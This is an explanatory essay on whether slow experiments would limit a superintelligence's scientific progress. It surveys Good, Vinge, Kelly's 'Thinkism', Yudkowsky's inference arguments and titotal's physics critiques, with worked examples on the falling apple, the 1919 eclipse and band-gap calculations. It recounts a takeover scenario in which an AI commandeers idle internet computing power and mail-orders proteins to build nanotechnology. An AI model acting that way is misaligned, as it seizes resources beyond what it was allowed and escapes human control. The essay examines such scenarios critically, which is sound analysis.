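# Is empirical science too slow for the rapid discoveries expected of superintelligence?

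## The argument and the scenarios it answers

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many people who expect it also expect it to produce decades of scientific discoveries in days, months or a few years. A forecast or story of this kind is a rapid-discovery scenario. Practising scientists and some AI researchers answer with the difficulty argument, the claim that such scenarios underrate how slow and messy empirical research is. Empirical research addresses questions that only observation or experiment can settle. For example, a biologist who wants to know whether a drug slows ageing in mice has to treat some mice and wait for them to grow old.

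Both hopes and fears about superintelligence depend on who is right. People who hope it will cure cancer soon after it arrives are assuming fast discovery, as are people who fear it would invent a decisive weapon before anyone could respond.

### Where the idea of rapid discovery comes from

The core of the idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. Muehlhauser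 and Salamon (2012) use it for a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on what their colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking power is gained by using thinking power to build better minds.

Good's argument is about designing machines. It covers physics and medicine only by implication, when he says that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

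Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) made the implication explicit. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected rapid progress by analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to try every design in the world, whereas people can run "what ifs" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations much faster still would open a similar gap between itself and us, and Vinge thought developments once expected in a million years would probably come within the next century. The analogy holds wherever a simulation is accurate enough to replace a real trial, and much of the later dispute is about how often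 that is the case.

In *Reinventing humanity*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts that overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics will bring about the Singularity, a period of tremendous change. He writes of progress about 1,000 times greater than that of the whole twentieth century, and expects disease to be virtually eliminated and life radically extended.

In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly quotes and attacks the usual example of a scenario with a timetable, which he credits only to "Singularitans". In it, a smarter-than-human AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, so it can work out what shape a new chain of amino acids will take. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such chains for customers, and a courier brings the proteins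 two days later. When mixed together, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound and can build more advanced nanotechnology.

Nearly all the waiting in this story is for synthesis and delivery. Nobody runs an experiment to check whether the proteins behave as the design predicts, and the first batch works. If it failed, as first batches in a laboratory usually do, the story would need another order, another delivery and some way to find out what went wrong. The total time would then depend on how many such rounds were needed.

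Current versions tend to be less specific about dates, and the two described here do not depend on the two-day courier. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that much of a superhuman AI's power will come from advancing science and technology, but grants that a scientist in 1850 would have had a very hard time guessing the next century's inventions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns of changes that happen far too fast for human institutions to handle.

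### Kelly's "Thinkism" and a reply

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, posted his essay on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008. He asks the reader to suppose that an AI undoubtedly smarter than humans appears on the web on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that people who expect an instant Singularity confuse intelligence with work. They assume that intelligence alone can solve problems, a belief he calls "thinkism". As evidence that people hold this belief, he cites an essay on why one should work toward the Singularity, which claimed that even humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think.

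He gives three main examples. No intelligence could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, because it does not contain enough of the right data. Getting the data requires experiments on living things, which take years, months, or at least days, and an observer's hurry does not speed up a cell's slow metabolism. No AI could review past nuclear experiments and produce working fusion in a day. And physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

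These cases are less alike than Kelly suggests, and superintelligence could shorten some of the delays much more easily than others. In ageing research the delay comes from the subject itself, because a study of lifespan takes about a lifetime. A collider is slow to build but produces enormous amounts of data once it runs, and a better designer might build it sooner or learn more from each collision. Fusion is somewhere in between, because people have to build and improve a long series of prototypes.

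Kelly also anticipates the answer that an AI could simulate a cell instead of growing one. He says simulations can run fast, but somebody still has to test them against the real thing, at its pace. When he restated the argument in 2017, he added that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He accepted that simplified models help identify the most promising paths.

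In 2008 he conceded that he saw nothing in the universe or in our minds that would prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one, and he thought it very possible that this would happen by 2045. He had "no doubt" that such a machine would speed up science, and he thought it would even ask questions no human would ask. But he denied that discoveries would come in "the minute, hour, day or year" of its appearance. He therefore concluded that readers "can relax", that the Singularity would always be near but never arrive, and that people would recognise it only afterwards, in benefits they had not foreseen.

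Kelly opens by promising that nobody needs to worry about the Singularity in their lifetime, but his examples rule out only a sudden transformation. If research went ten times as fast, a century's worth would take a decade, and most of his readers have more than a decade left to live. By 2017 he was more sceptical, doubting that "smarter than humans" meant anything because intelligence has many dimensions. But he was also more guarded. He put the chance of an AI singularity above zero, said he could be wrong, and agreed that people should work on making AI friendly.

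*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to the original essay, accepts that science needs experiments. Its main objection is that Kelly treats the number and speed of experiments as fixed, when both depend on who is doing the research. It argues that a more intelligent agent needs less information to reach a given conclusion, and might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one does from a thousand. It also lists four remedies for slow experiments: run them faster, make them smaller and more efficient, run many at once, and choose the useful ones to begin with. Automated drug screening already ran many experiments at once, with a machine that tested 1,536 compounds in one cycle using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

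The reply supports its first claim with historical examples. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded balloon flight came in 1783. Lenses existed some 2,700 years ago, many centuries before microscopes that could show cells. Somebody clever enough might have invented both sooner. These examples show that thought is sometimes what is missing, but they come from a selected set of inventions whose ingredients turned out to be available, so they give little evidence of how many of today's open problems are like that.

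*Think Twice* also imagines a mind that runs ten million times faster than a human one, and dismisses as absurd the idea that such a speedup would have a negligible effect on science. The same number can also support Kelly's argument. For a mind at that speed, a cell culture that needs one day to grow would take about 27,000 years of subjective time. The machine could plan each experiment with extraordinary care, as the reply argues, but it would spend nearly all its time waiting for results. So the two sides disagree less about whether experiments are necessary than about how many a superintelligence would need and how much it could shorten each one.

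### Others who make the argument

People with quite different experience have made the argument. Ramez Naam, a novelist who had earlier worked on software at Microsoft, came to it from computing. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a 2014 debate with the futurist George Dvorsky, Naam said he was entirely convinced that smarter-than-human machines were possible in principle, but thought them much harder to build and further off than enthusiasts believed. He pointed to NP-hard computational problems, on which exponentially more computing power yields something like linear progress. He saw a similar pattern in drug development, where "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards) describes exponentially slowing progress. Dvorsky replied that running many processors in parallel might make up for such deficiencies, and that an AI might not need huge computing power to do serious damage.

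Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Ceglowski, mocks the whole idea of AI takeover. Ceglowski argues that intelligent creatures need a long childhood of dealing with the world, where events take seconds or longer, and that an early AI would have to learn from humans at a human pace. He also argues that much of what we call intelligence lies in a civilisation rather than in single minds, so the best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip. The second argument has held up better than the first, because AI developers avoided the need for a childhood by training systems on text that people had already written. But that text contains only what people have recorded, so it doesn't help with the unmeasured cells in Kelly's argument.

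A computational physicist who writes as titotal has based the argument on the limits of simulations in his field. Working biologists often raise the same objection from their experience in the lab, where the pace of an experiment depends on how quickly cultures grow and animals develop.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind current AI, belongs on the list with a qualification. He argues for uncertainty, which is also a reason to doubt confident forecasts of slow progress. His 2022 blog post *Superintelligence* responded to a newspaper article that quoted Mo Gawdat, formerly of Google, as expecting 20,000 years of progress in the next hundred. Bengio wrote that such predictions have no scientific basis. Research can stall for a long time, as the attempt to unify the forces of physics has, or leap ahead after a breakthrough, as deep learning did. He was confident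 that people could build AIs smarter than themselves but much less sure that these could be vastly smarter, because the difficulty of many computational problems grows exponentially. He concluded that governments should start regulating at once, since nobody knew how fast the technology would come.

His estimate of the danger then rose sharply. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and a statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told a US Senate committee that he had cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and twenty years. He went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. None of this required him to accept Gawdat's 20,000 years,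 since a person can be alarmed about AI and still think such multipliers have no basis.

### How strong the claim is, and what it rests on

People who say science is too slow for superintelligence may mean very different things. The weakest version of the claim is that discovery will not be instant. Kelly holds this version, which contradicts only a few scenarios, including the one in his nanotechnology passage.

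A stronger version of the argument is that science could speed up perhaps tenfold, but no more. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast a similar speedup, in which AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, but he offers this as a hopeful prediction, not a ceiling. A tenfold speedup would fit thirty years of research into three, so anyone who accepts it concedes the slower rapid-discovery scenarios and disputes only those that take days or months.

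The strongest version of the argument is that superintelligence would hardly speed up discovery at all. It has no obvious defender, and Kelly rejects it outright. Naam's remarks on exponential difficulty would support it if they held for research in general, but Naam expects huge progress against disease in the coming decades. The strongest version still matters because readers who take "you can relax" at face value may need something like it to be true.

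All three versions are compatible with superintelligence being possible, and even with its arriving soon. The difficulty argument is about what happens afterwards, and in its full form it uses six premises:

1. **Existing data do not settle the questions.** However well an AI reads the literature on ageing, the observations that would decide between the theories are not in it.
2. **Computation cannot replace the missing experiments.** Besides Kelly's point about testing, there is a theoretical one: Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that even when we know a system's rules, neither humans nor AIs can always jump ahead of its own steps to see what it will do.
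3. **Experiments have a minimum duration.** This matters most for serial experiments, which must follow one another because each depends on the result of the last. A million copies of an AI cannot run the tenth before the ninth is in.
4. **Extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.** Past some point, a smarter researcher with the same equipment and data gets only a little further.
5. **AI research is itself subject to these limits.** Kelly added this in 2017, when he wrote that inventing new kinds of minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error.
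6. **Dangerous scenarios depend on fast discovery.** Without this premise, slow science is no reason to relax.

The first three claims depend on one another more than the list suggests. If existing data are enough to answer a question, or a simulation can supply what is missing, the length of the experiment doesn't matter. The fourth claim is separate and could be true even of mathematics, which doesn't have to wait for biological processes. If the fifth is false, AI systems could become far more capable while laboratory science continued at about its present pace.

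## How much can be inferred from little data

The difficulty argument starts from the claim that existing data do not settle the open questions of science. Yudkowsky has argued nearly the opposite. He thinks people use only a tiny part of the information in what they observe, so a much better reasoner could learn a great deal before it needed new observations. He made this case in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story followed by a moral that includes a much-disputed sentence about a falling apple.

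### The alien message

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy start to change brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Read as ones and zeros, the changes form a grid of about 4.2 million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. Nothing more comes for ten years. Physicists and cryptographers spend that time looking for structure, and two theories survive. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other as a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change according to simple rules. Then a second grid arrives, and ten years later a third, and people realize that the grids are frames of a film. After some millennia, the aliens sending it start trying to teach humanity their word for "rock". By then people have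 worked out much of the physics of the aliens' universe, and they later break into it by ordering the local equivalent of proteins by mail, much as in the scenario that Kelly attacks.

The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the slow aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still prefer Newton's mechanics. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

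"Bayesian" refers to a rule for revising beliefs. A reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability in advance, and after each observation changes the odds between any two of them according to how well each predicted it:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds before × (probability of the observation if A is true ÷ probability if B is true)

Suppose someone thinks A is 1,000 times as likely as B, and then sees something that had a 5% chance under A and a 50% chance under B. The odds in favor of A drop to 100 to 1. If the observation had been equally likely under both, the odds would have stayed at 1,000 to 1.

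This rule does not determine the starting probabilities. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, assigns higher ones to simpler hypotheses. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its starting weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The method then discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far and predicts the next piece of data from the weighted outputs of the rest. No real machine could carry this out in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine which of them will ever produce an output.

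Yudkowsky considers Solomonoff induction the theoretical limit on how much can be inferred from data. He accepts that one bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and that it carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. But he thinks people who hear of a limit wrongly assume it must be near their own level.

In principle, a great deal can be inferred from little data. Thirty well-chosen yes-or-no observations are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a billion, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits. But most of those bits may be irrelevant to the question, and Yudkowsky's own story shows how much this matters. After ten years of work, the best minds of an unusually clever world still had two incompatible theories. The first 128 bits of the second grid, which took about two minutes to arrive, ruled out the leading versions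 of the cellular automaton theory. The third grid then forced a major revision of the remaining theory.

The story also includes a good way to get more out of old data. Teachers show brilliant students only the first 32 rows of a grid, ask them for a theory, and check how well it predicts the other 224 rows. A superintelligence could test many ideas without a new experiment by forming theories from part of any large set of measurements and checking them against the rest.

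### Three frames of a falling apple

Fifteen years after the story appeared, titotal published an analysis of the apple sentence. On titotal's reading, the machine would assign a high probability to Newtonian gravity after three frames, and a decent probability to general relativity after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky claimed less than this, since a machine can consider a hypothesis without finding it probable. To defend the reading, titotal argues that merely producing the equations would be no achievement, because a monkey at a typewriter could do it, and that what matters is whether the machine learns something it can use.

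According to the analysis, the machine would indeed learn a lot from the first few images. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near the middle of the red patch move further than markings near its edge, while some disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. From this the machine could infer that the patch is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that the object's speed changes. After that, each frame adds less than the one before, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

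The third frame provides little information. At 30 frames a second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second. An apple dropped from rest at the first frame has fallen about 0.5 cm by the second and 2.2 cm by the third. It falls 1.1 cm further in the second interval than in the first, and that difference gives the machine its only estimate of the acceleration. The machine can't tell whether the acceleration is constant, because a constant acceleration will fit any three positions exactly. To express the result in metres and seconds, it must already know the size of the apple and the time between frames.

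Many theories fit these frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull everything with the same force. Objects might respond to some hidden property like electric charge, or speed up unless something stops them. To arrive at Newton's law, the machine would have to imagine an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. Even then it would have no evidence that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, since the apple's distance from the centre of the Earth hardly changes.

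A second apple in the picture would make the inference harder, because the two would fall side by side and show no sign of attracting each other. For apples of 100 grams half a metre apart, titotal puts the attraction at about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. The acceleration titotal derives from this is about ten times too small, but even the correct acceleration would move each apple only roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. Henry Cavendish needed a lead ball of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure against draughts to measure such a force in the 1790s.

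Relativity is much harder to detect. At the Earth's surface its corrections to Newton are of order GM/(Rc²), or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of 2.2 cm, that is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If one pixel covers a millimetre, the effect is some 65 million times smaller than a pixel. Even a perfect camera would hardly help, because the machine could attribute the difference to slightly stronger or weaker gravity. Both theories therefore give the three frames practically the same probability, so the frames barely change the odds the machine had assigned based on the theories' simplicity.

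In the comments on LessWrong, a discussion site where titotal also posted the analysis, titotal and a commenter disagreed about whether Newton's or Einstein's theory is simpler. Newton's is simpler according to titotal, because it takes fewer symbols, is easier to compute and doesn't need curved spacetime. The commenter objected that Solomonoff induction counts only the length of a law, regardless of how hard its consequences are to compute. Einstein's equations are short for anyone who knows the mathematics of curved spaces, and a superintelligence might have spent the equivalent of many lifetimes on that mathematics. In reply, titotal agreed that relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light. But a machine with only three pictures knows none of this. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

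Others looked for evidence elsewhere in the picture. Shadows, water drops and the coloured fringes that a lens produces might reveal how light behaves, and Einstein arrived at relativity through questions about light. But a webcam records only the total light in three broad colour bands at each point, which is far too little to reconstruct a spectrum. One commenter guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, whereas an image can supply a couple of megabytes. Another answered that a program that reproduces the image must also describe the camera, the planet, the apple and how they all produce pixels, which takes much more space than the laws. The simplest complete program might then combine the wrong physics with a shorter description of everything else. The two pictures in titotal's essay are an example, because both came from computer graphics software that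 used neither Newtonian gravity nor relativity.

Searching through possible programs also takes a lot of computation. A commenter noted that a very compact program for drawing three-dimensional scenes takes 64 bytes. If every atom in the Milky Way tested programs for a century, at a million seconds per program, they would get through only the programs of up to about 30 bytes. A physical superintelligence would therefore have to guess well instead of trying every program, and good guesses usually draw on experience that this machine doesn't have.

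LessWrong members have also tried something like the alien message. One posted a file of numbers produced by a hidden rule and gave readers two weeks to work out the rule. They worked out all of it in two days. The organiser took this as evidence of what intelligence can do, but thought the puzzle was too easy because the file used a standard number format and recorded everything the system did. Scientists usually get a few noisy measurements from a much larger system.

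Yudkowsky's sentence is easiest to defend if it is only about thinking of a hypothesis. In *Changing the Definition of Science*, another essay from 2008, he describes how the machine might do this. It sees that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. To avoid having bodies act on each other at a distance, it looks for a more local theory, introduces a universal speed limit, and concludes that general relativity "might be worth testing". A mind that explored enough mathematics could well get that far. But it could have listed relativity as a hypothesis without seeing the apple, and the apple gives it almost no reason to prefer relativity to the other hypotheses on its list. In rapid-discovery scenarios, an AI that orders proteins from a laboratory must also determine which of its theories about them is true.

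### Einstein and the eclipse

No real AI would be as short of data as the one in the thought experiment, as titotal says. It would start with the whole scientific literature, so a fairer test is how much the best human reasoners have inferred from the data of their time. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, though they list several ways of needing fewer. Their main historical example is general relativity. They say the theory was not tested on new data for eight years, until Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised photographs of stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares say the wait blocked no real progress because the theory had already explained Mercury's orbit.

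The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier put the excess at 38 arcseconds (1/3,600ths of a degree) a century, the figure titotal also uses, and later work raised it to about 43. General relativity gives an excess of 43, and it has no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to get that answer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that scientists discounted this success only because the data were older than the theory. They consider "only new observations count" a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating. Bayes's rule supports this view, since it doesn't include the date of an observation. Old data are weaker evidence only when someone has fitted the theory to them.

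The eclipse of 29 May 1919 came three and a half years after Einstein finished general relativity in November 1915, not the eight years they give. Eight years is the time since 1911, when he first worked out how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and that prediction was wrong. According to *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (2020), he calculated 0.83 arcseconds for a ray that grazes the Sun, while the finished theory gives 1.75. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) explains that half the full value follows if gravity acts on light but space is not curved, and that astronomers at the time called this the Newtonian prediction.

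Several expeditions tried to check Einstein's 1911 prediction of how much gravity bends light. One went to Brazil in 1912, and *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) describes two teams that travelled to the Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, led by Erwin Finlay-Freundlich of Berlin and William Campbell of the Lick Observatory in California. Rain, cloud and the outbreak of war prevented the measurements. *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses* (2026) suggests that Freundlich would have been the first to measure the effect if he had joined a different party that year. He would have found about twice the deflection Einstein had predicted. This would have refuted the 1911 figure, but it would have been even stronger evidence against the view that gravity does not affect light, and it might have led Einstein sooner to the curvature of space that his calculation had left out.

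Einstein found the error in his earlier theory without any eclipse data, which supports Yudkowsky. How much he owed to older data is less clear. In *Einstein's Speed*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein had almost nothing to go on except Mercury's orbit and, as far as Yudkowsky knew, used that only at the end. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed in the comments. He wrote that Einstein had spent 1913 to 1915 on a wrong version of the theory, and that one of the main reasons he gave it up was that it predicted too small a motion for Mercury, by a factor of two. Another commenter pointed out that Einstein also relied on facts every physicist knew, such as the near-perfect accuracy of Newton's law and the equal acceleration of all falling bodies. Each of these facts fits on one line but summarizes an enormous number of measurements.

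Yudkowsky and Soares still seem right that the wait did little harm. Karl Schwarzschild solved Einstein's equations for the space around a star within months of their publication, and Einstein applied them to gravitational waves in 1916 and to the whole universe in 1917. The long delay came earlier, when the anomaly in Mercury's orbit went 56 years without a correct explanation. Le Verrier had attributed it to an undiscovered planet, which was a sensible guess because he had found Neptune by the same reasoning. A more capable mind might have found the correct explanation decades before Einstein did.

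But the same history is a poor reason to trust a theory before anyone has checked it. Einstein worked on the wrong equations for two years, and a measurement helped to correct him. He is also an exceptional case, remembered because he turned out to be right. One commenter on *Einstein's Speed* asked what share of scientists who reasoned like Einstein had been right, and nobody knows. Another LessWrong user observed that even an outstanding theorist who narrows thousands of candidate theories to four has a three in four chance of being wrong if nothing else helps to choose among them.

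New observations can also mislead. One astronomer who had worked on the 1918 eclipse reported that the measurements definitely ruled out Einstein's value, according to *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019). *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) adds that eclipse observations never tested Einstein's theory very stringently, and that their margins of error did not always include his prediction. Even in 1973, a University of Texas expedition measured a deflection of 1.66 arcseconds with an uncertainty of 0.19. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner would presumably have trusted the Mercury result over the 1918 eclipse report, and would have been right to do so.

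Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a much quicker test. A civilisation with spaceflight could compare clocks on satellites and have an answer in less than a day. In 1915, however, nobody had atomic clocks or rockets that could reach orbit, and building them took about half a century.

### Where theories outnumber the data

Particle physics has many theories but few results that help physicists choose between them. The Standard Model, the current theory of particles and their interactions, took shape by the mid-1970s and agrees with nearly everything that colliders have measured. Physicists are sure it is incomplete, because it leaves out gravity and has no particle that could account for dark matter. They have proposed many extensions, but they have no result that contradicts most of them. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva found the Higgs boson in 2012, after theorists predicted it in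 1964, but has since found none of the additional particles that many theorists expected.

String theory, the best-known attempt to include gravity, is an extreme example. A common estimate gives it around 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, each describing a universe with different physics. Singling out one would take about 1,660 bits of relevant information. The collider records vastly more than that every second, but nearly all of it only confirms what the Standard Model already predicts. A commenter on a blog post by Gelman (2015), *gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation of bayes*, quoted the philosopher Imre Lakatos's point that it is no success for Newton's theory that dropped stones fall, "no matter how often this is repeated". A superintelligence also can't search every past collision, because the detectors keep only a tiny fraction of them and discard the rest within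 moments.

In December 2015, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider reported a slight excess of photon pairs at one energy, a possible sign of a new particle. Theorists wrote some 500 papers to explain it. By August 2016 the teams had collected more data and the excess had disappeared. Better reasoners would have been more cautious about such a weak signal, but they too would have needed the extra data to be sure it was only noise.

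Even in particle physics, old data might be more useful than they seem. The Standard Model contains about 19 numbers, including the masses of the electron and the quarks, that physicists have measured but cannot explain. Nobody knows whether any theory can produce all of them from a few simple principles, but one that did would convince most physicists without a new collider, just as existing measurements of Mercury's orbit supported general relativity.

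Some questions in biology can be answered from existing data, while others require new measurements. Laboratories had already determined enough protein structures for AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, to learn to predict many others. But nobody has recorded what a drug invented this year does to people who take it for thirty years, and analysis of older data, however skilled, can't supply those measurements.

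## Whether computation can replace experiment

It may be possible to calculate a quantity that nobody has measured. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter very accurately, and an AI with internet access could look them up. It might then work out how a new drug or alloy behaves before anyone has made it. The second premise of the difficulty argument is that such calculations can't replace the missing experiments. titotal defended this premise in a 2023 essay, using the calculation of band gaps in computational physics as an example, and went on to criticise an AI takeover scenario.

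### The band-gap problem

The band gap of a semiconductor or an insulator is the width of a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED, the light a solar cell can absorb and how a transistor works. In an essay, titotal asks how long a computer would need to find the band gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1%, given only its composition and crystal structure.

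In principle the answer follows from one equation, Schrödinger's:

ĤΨ = EΨ

Here E is the energy, Ĥ represents the motion of the electrons and the forces on them, and the wavefunction Ψ describes all the electrons together. Because electrons repel one another, Ψ needs a separate number for every possible arrangement of them. If a grid divides space into K points along each dimension, one electron has K³ possible positions and N electrons have K³ᴺ possible arrangements. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With only ten grid points per dimension, its wavefunction consists of 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The repeating unit of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, has 76 electrons and would need 10²²⁸ numbers.

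Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point. That takes only K³ numbers, or a thousand in this example. As Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, DFT would be exact if anyone knew one component of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the subtler quantum effects of electrons on one another. Nobody does, so every calculation approximates it. The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if their density were the same everywhere. A more accurate method, GW, represents the interactions between electrons in more detail.

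The cost of LDA grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and that of GW with the fourth power. For illustration, titotal supposes that a 128-core computer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 valence electrons (the outer ones, which matter most) and ignores all other differences in speed between the methods:

| Valence electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
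| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

The lower rows of the table rarely matter for a perfect crystal, because its structure repeats. The smallest repeating unit of silicon, for example, has only eight valence electrons. Those rows often matter for surfaces, large biological molecules and crystals with impurities.

Even full GW, the computationally intensive method, misses the 1% target. In the 2006 comparison that titotal cites, LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more, and a fast version of GW is sometimes off by 20% or more. Full GW is off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. More computing time would not remove these errors, because they come from the methods' approximations.

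### What a better method could do

These figures apply to particular methods and don't set a lower limit on the computation a better method would need. A table of 10⁸⁴ numbers is necessary only if a method lists every arrangement, and DFT already gives useful answers without doing so. GW's running time doesn't have to grow with the fourth power of the number of electrons either, since physicists have written versions in which it grows with the cube. If such a version took the same 100 minutes for 100 electrons, the calculation for 10,000 would take 190 years instead of 19,000.

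Some of the remaining error may arise because standard GW calculations hold the atoms still, whereas real atoms vibrate even at absolute zero. In diamond, these vibrations narrow the gap of about 5.5 electronvolts (eV) by a few tenths of an eV, which could account for most of the 8%. A theorist who wanted the best possible value for diamond would correct for them, and a superintelligence could presumably devise tailored corrections for many other materials.

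Against this, titotal argues that mathematics limits the accuracy anyone can reach in a finite time, so we can't assume that an AI will find a good enough approximation. That is fair, but titotal also concedes that nobody knows where the limit is. Complexity theorists have proved that a quick way to compute the exact exchange-correlation functional for every possible system would also solve problems that most experts consider hard even for quantum computers. But such proofs concern worst cases, built from artificial systems that encode difficult puzzles, and ordinary cases can be much easier. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities, but in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through one set of 85,900 points. Physics also gives a reason for optimism about ordinary materials. If a crystal settles quickly into its lowest-energy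 state in the laboratory, a quantum computer should be able to simulate the process.

Quantum computers would also solve the storage problem. Ten quantum bits can represent 1,024 positions, slightly more than the thousand available to each electron in the example, so 280 quantum bits could hold the wavefunction of all 28 electrons. But nobody could read out all 10⁸⁴ numbers, since each measurement reveals only one arrangement of the electrons. Engineers would also have to prepare the right state and protect it from errors. In 2023, titotal expected quantum computers to remain useless in practice for many years.

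### Machine-learned functionals

In the same essay, titotal was doubtful about machine learning, writing that it could provide better starting guesses for a calculation, or imitate DFT faster, but that a model trained on DFT results can't be more accurate than DFT. titotal allowed for one exception, a better exchange-correlation functional, and Microsoft has since produced one for molecules.

Its functional, Skala, is a small neural network. Luise and colleagues trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all calculated with wavefunction methods, which are accurate but require too much computation for large molecules. They then tested it on a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, after removing from the training data any molecule of more than two atoms that also appeared in the test. Skala had an average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole, against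 3.2 for the best established functional in the comparison, and was the most accurate on 32 of the 55 sets. That established functional is a hybrid, meaning it includes a quantum-mechanical term that takes a lot of computation, and hybrids took three to six times as long as Skala to run.

Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole before they rely on a calculation to predict an experiment. Skala, a functional developed by Luise and colleagues, achieved this for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, provided its training data covered that kind of molecule. For compounds of transition metals such as iron, it was only about as good as existing functionals. Materials whose electrons interact very strongly are harder still, because nobody can yet produce enough accurate training data for them.

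Band gaps are a hard test for Skala because its training data included no crystals. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) compared its band gaps with measured ones for 15 materials in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*. The average error was 0.43 eV, against 1.41 eV for LDA and between 0.40 and 0.44 eV for three widely used hybrids. For silicon, whose gap is 1.1 eV, an error of 0.43 eV would be nearly 40%. Skala's average error rose to 0.78 eV when they used a common shortcut for the inner electrons. In a separate test, Skala predicted slightly too small a size for all ten crystals.

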